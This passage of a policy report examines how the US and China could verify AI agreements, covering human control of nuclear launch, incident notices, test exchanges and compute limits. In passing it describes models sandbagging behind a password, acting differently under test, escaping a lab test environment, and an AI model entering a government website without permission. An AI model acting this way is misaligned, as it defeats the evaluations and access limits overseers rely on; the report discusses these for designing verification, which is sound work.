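It is also unclear which systems an inspection should cover. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks can give leaders false confidence in what they are told. If an image-recognition program at an intelligence agency wrongly reported that mobile missile launchers were leaving their garages, the report could push a president toward a nuclear decision, even though inspectors would find no AI in the nuclear command system itself.

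### Why a person's presence does not prove control

Even if inspectors could somehow confirm that only a person can send the launch order, a leader whose only information came from software would have nothing to judge the software's advice against, as Lin points out.

Recognising a false alarm in November 1979 required information beyond the sensor data. Somebody had loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed a realistic Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for a real one, because a good training tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce.

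People often defer to a machine instead of checking for themselves. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) measured this automation bias in students who had to watch several gauges and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, while others had only the gauges. The researchers told those with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

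When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave bad advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases.

Training does not remove the problem. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not appeared. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with more knowledge.

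These percentages show that a person can have full authority to reject a machine's advice, and the evidence to do so, and still follow it. They can't be applied directly to nuclear decisions, though. A president deciding whether to start a nuclear war would presumably hesitate more than a student in a flight simulator, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false.

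To check human control meaningfully, an inspector would have to know what the person could consult apart from the program, how long they had to decide, and how often they overruled the program. A government could measure the last of these by slipping false alarms into its own exercises. If its officers approved a response to all of 20 false alarms, for example, their approval would be a formality. Neither government is known to publish such figures, and its rival would have little reason to believe them if it did.

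### Partial evidence of human control

Without direct verification, each government would have to piece together evidence from several weaker sources. Some of it exists already.

Published doctrine and law show what a government tells its forces to do. They also make policy changes easier to notice, especially in the United States, where Congress debates such rules. An officer ordered to install an automatic launch mode could point to the published rule and object. But a secret order can override a public document, and a government planning to cheat would leave the document in place. China has also published much less than the United States about who makes nuclear decisions.

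A description of procedures would be more useful. Each government could state how many people must approve an order, whether the warning reaches the leader through more than one channel, and whether anyone checks the raw sensor data. The other could check that description against what it already knows and against previous years' descriptions. The main risk is omission, because a truthful account of peacetime procedure could leave out an emergency mode that bypasses most of the people involved.

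The two sides could use expert exchanges to work out what the person in the loop has to do. Lin thinks phrases such as "meaningful human control" are better than "human control" alone because they draw attention to the person's role, but "meaningful" also needs defining. Russia opposed the phrase in December 2024 on the grounds that it lacks a clear definition in international law, according to the Arms Control Association. Experts could agree on a more concrete requirement, such as a minimum review time. The exchanges would be less useful for checking compliance, because scholars who are free to talk to foreigners rarely know how the real system works, and officials who do know would come with prepared answers.

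Joint exercises would test people instead of documents. American and Chinese officers could each work through the same simulated false alarm while observers recorded who had to approve what and how long it took. This could expose a procedure that looks sound on paper but leaves the decision-maker only 40 seconds to decide. But a government could run the exercise with a system that it would never use in war. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares a similar difficulty with AI models to malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment and acts only on a real target.

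Intelligence is the only one of these sources that doesn't depend on what the other government chooses to show. A spy or an intercepted manual could reveal an automatic launch mode directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies checks on large-scale computing, lists the drawbacks of intelligence in that field: it is adversarial, its effectiveness is unclear, and third parties can hardly confirm its findings. All of these would apply here, and the rival could also plant false documents. Hacking into a nuclear command system to see how it works would also be dangerous, because the other side might think the intrusion was preparation for an attack.

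Whistleblowers could reveal as much as spies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but note that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. In nuclear command, few people know the whole system, and governments choose them for their reliability. The Pentagon continuously evaluates Americans who work with nuclear weapons, checking their finances, conduct and mental health. A Chinese officer who disclosed a launch procedure would risk an espionage charge. A government could also send a false whistleblower to reassure its rival or embarrass it.

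If all of these sources gave consistent evidence for years, each government might reasonably become more confident that a person still makes the decision in the other country. But it would not know this for certain, and it would have no warning if the other government changed its system during a crisis.

The nuclear forces themselves may be a better target for verification. Lin argues that the danger of AI in nuclear command depends on the forces it serves. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a leader may feel forced to launch them on warning, before enemy warheads land. Missiles that could survive an attack give a leader time to wait and check. Satellites can count silos, and inspectors could confirm that a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles. An agreement on silos and warhead storage would give a leader more time to question a machine's advice, though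 it would not prove that a person makes the decision. It would also be a far larger concession than the Lima statement, and Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

### Checking incident notices

With the incident channel, the difficulty is silence, which can mean either that there was no incident or that a government concealed one. A little arithmetic shows how likely concealment is to fail. Suppose a government conceals *k* serious incidents, and outsiders have a probability *d* of discovering each one, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − *d*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one comes to light is:

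1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

With five concealed incidents, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 67 percent if *d* is 0.2, but about 10 percent if *d* is 0.02. At the lower rate, a government could conceal 34 incidents and still have a slightly better than even chance that none would be discovered. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *d* for AI incidents.

The value of *d* probably varies widely. If a Chinese model damaged an American hospital's computers, the hospital would have evidence of it. If a model broke out of its test environment inside a laboratory and the staff shut it down an hour later, only the laboratory would have the records. The channel is therefore hardest to check for the incidents where a notice would be most valuable, because the other side would be unlikely to learn about them otherwise.

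The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If one security service suppresses all news of AI incidents, the five incidents would tend to stay hidden together, and one defector might reveal them all. In the extreme case, the chance of discovering any of them would be 20 percent, the same as for a single incident, instead of 67 percent. The formula also ignores timing, so it counts an incident discovered two years late, which is evidence of a breach but too late to serve as a warning.

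Without a defined threshold, the check fails even when *d* is high, because a government can admit that an incident happened and still deny that it had to report it. A breach is established only if both governments accept that the incident required a notice. If the chance that they both accept this is *q* for each discovered incident, the chance of at least one agreed breach is 1 − (1 − *dq*)^*k*.

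If *d* is 0.9, at least one of the five will almost certainly be discovered. But if *q* is 0.1, the chance of an agreed breach is only about 38 percent, and if *q* is zero, the chance is zero. These numbers are also illustrative. Without a published definition, *q* is probably low.

A clear definition of a reportable incident would help more than better surveillance. For example, the two governments could require notice within 24 hours whenever a model had operated for more than an hour on computers it had no permission to use. Under that rule, the decision to report the OpenAI model's entry into an Australian government website in June 2026 would have depended partly on how long it lasted, which computer logs can record, instead of on whether somebody thought it was serious. A government could still conceal incidents or bury an important notice among trivial ones. Harack and colleagues rate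 agreements on detecting and responding to computing emergencies as unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable in five years.

### Checking exchanges on model testing

If the two countries exchanged testing methods, as Bessent said they expected to, each government would know whether it had received a document but would find it harder to judge whether the other had shared its best methods. Harack and colleagues rate the sharing of knowledge about AI risks as verifiable today, but with political limitations, because the sender has to accept the risk that the knowledge will be misused.

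One practical check would use open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the parameters. American and Chinese testers could apply the same method to the same model and compare scores. If the Chinese team reported that a model could not help with a biological weapon and the American team found that it could, one team would have a weaker test or be hiding a result. Neither side would have to reveal anything about its own unreleased models.

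Test results for a secret model are much harder to verify. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify three difficulties: ensuring the testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure what they are supposed to. A company could hand over a weaker version of its model, so the hash of the tested model would have to match that of the model in use. The two sides could run the test in a secure area of a chip that accepts only code both have approved. Some Nvidia chips already have such areas, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

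A test result could be misleading even if the test uses the right model and a secure chip. Developers can train a model to hide an ability unless it receives a password, which is a form of sandbagging. Exchanging tests also makes cheating easier, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend that governments keep some of their tests secret. This limits how much the two sides can share.

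### Checking limits on AI development

No known text from the summits limits AI development, for example by capping the size of a training run, but researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could check compliance with such a limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would verify an agreement of this kind.

Most proposals limit computing power because AI developers need thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than data or code. They usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval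 and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

Daley considers a milder bargain in which each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without either having to stop. He thinks both might accept this if they expected the race to continue and wanted to avoid surprises. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to agree.

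According to Baker and colleagues, a government would have to confirm that the other government has described its declared computing work accurately and is doing no undeclared work elsewhere.

#### Finding hidden data centers

National technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, are the obvious way to look for undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100 chips. The figure comes from a study in which an image-recognition program found every data center above that size and missed every one below it. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling equipment that would look odd on most buildings of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits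 inside a 12-meter container.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

Whether satellites are good enough depends on the limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. On this rough assumption, the time needed to reach three of the proposed limits is:

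| Limit on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A site that satellites would probably miss could break the strictest limit in a month. Breaking the loosest limit would take something like 100,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. But a loose limit permits more powerful models, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Governments would therefore have to lower the limit over time, which would make satellites less useful.

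#### Accounting for chips

Because small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory. Few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and where it goes. They would also need access to China's chip factories.

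Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

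Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide network for this would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from somewhere else.

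*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying out such checks on American export controls first. The simplest include live video tours of data centers, directed by an auditor, and short-notice requests for a buyer to send back particular chips, which a smuggler who had already sold them could not do. Such trials would provide practical experience, but Beijing might see the checks as part of an American effort to hold China back. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market.

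#### Inspecting sites and records

Once the chips are at known sites, inspectors can count them, install cameras and check that none leave. Counting does not reveal what the chips are computing, but inspectors could partly address this by limiting the cables between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that only answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. This limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

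A site's owner could also account for the site's computing time. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, 200,000 are left. At the rate assumed above, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than a third of the strictest limit, so the inspectors would not need to know how the owner used the remaining hours.

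Confirming the 7 million is the hard part. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results, but this would require a data center that both governments trusted with their secrets. Devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips, so that an owner could not invent a history later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a method, which would provide raw evidence of computing work.

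Monitoring power use and network traffic is a cruder check. Ansari cites a test in which software used these signals to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy. The test took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to disguise the training.

#### How soon the methods could be ready

| Method | Estimated readiness | Main weakness |
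|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Works now for sites above about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | Ready now (Ansari) | Needs access and many inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on people's loyalty |
| Timing signals to locate chips | Near term (Ansari) | Stolen keys |
| Recording devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) | Both sides must trust the devices |
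| Meters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread (Ansari) | Older chips lack them |
| Full system for rules on data centers | Not today, but feasible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Needs political will |

The estimate of several months for recording devices looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues themselves say that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using them at scale. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both these devices and built-in chip features until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they examined need years of work, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so two governments willing to admit inspectors could start much sooner.

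Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at three types of nuclear treaty and found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each, although weaker earlier systems had failed significantly. This made him cautiously optimistic about checking the largest AI projects. However, the nuclear systems took decades to develop, and scientists spent about 20 years on the concepts behind the one for the nuclear test ban.

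Daley is more worried about politics. Better monitoring tools also extract more secrets from the same data, so the country under inspection may respond by sharing less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement in the other country can use to demand more intrusive inspections, and those demands increase the fear of spying. No measurement can determine how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which would have required the inspections.
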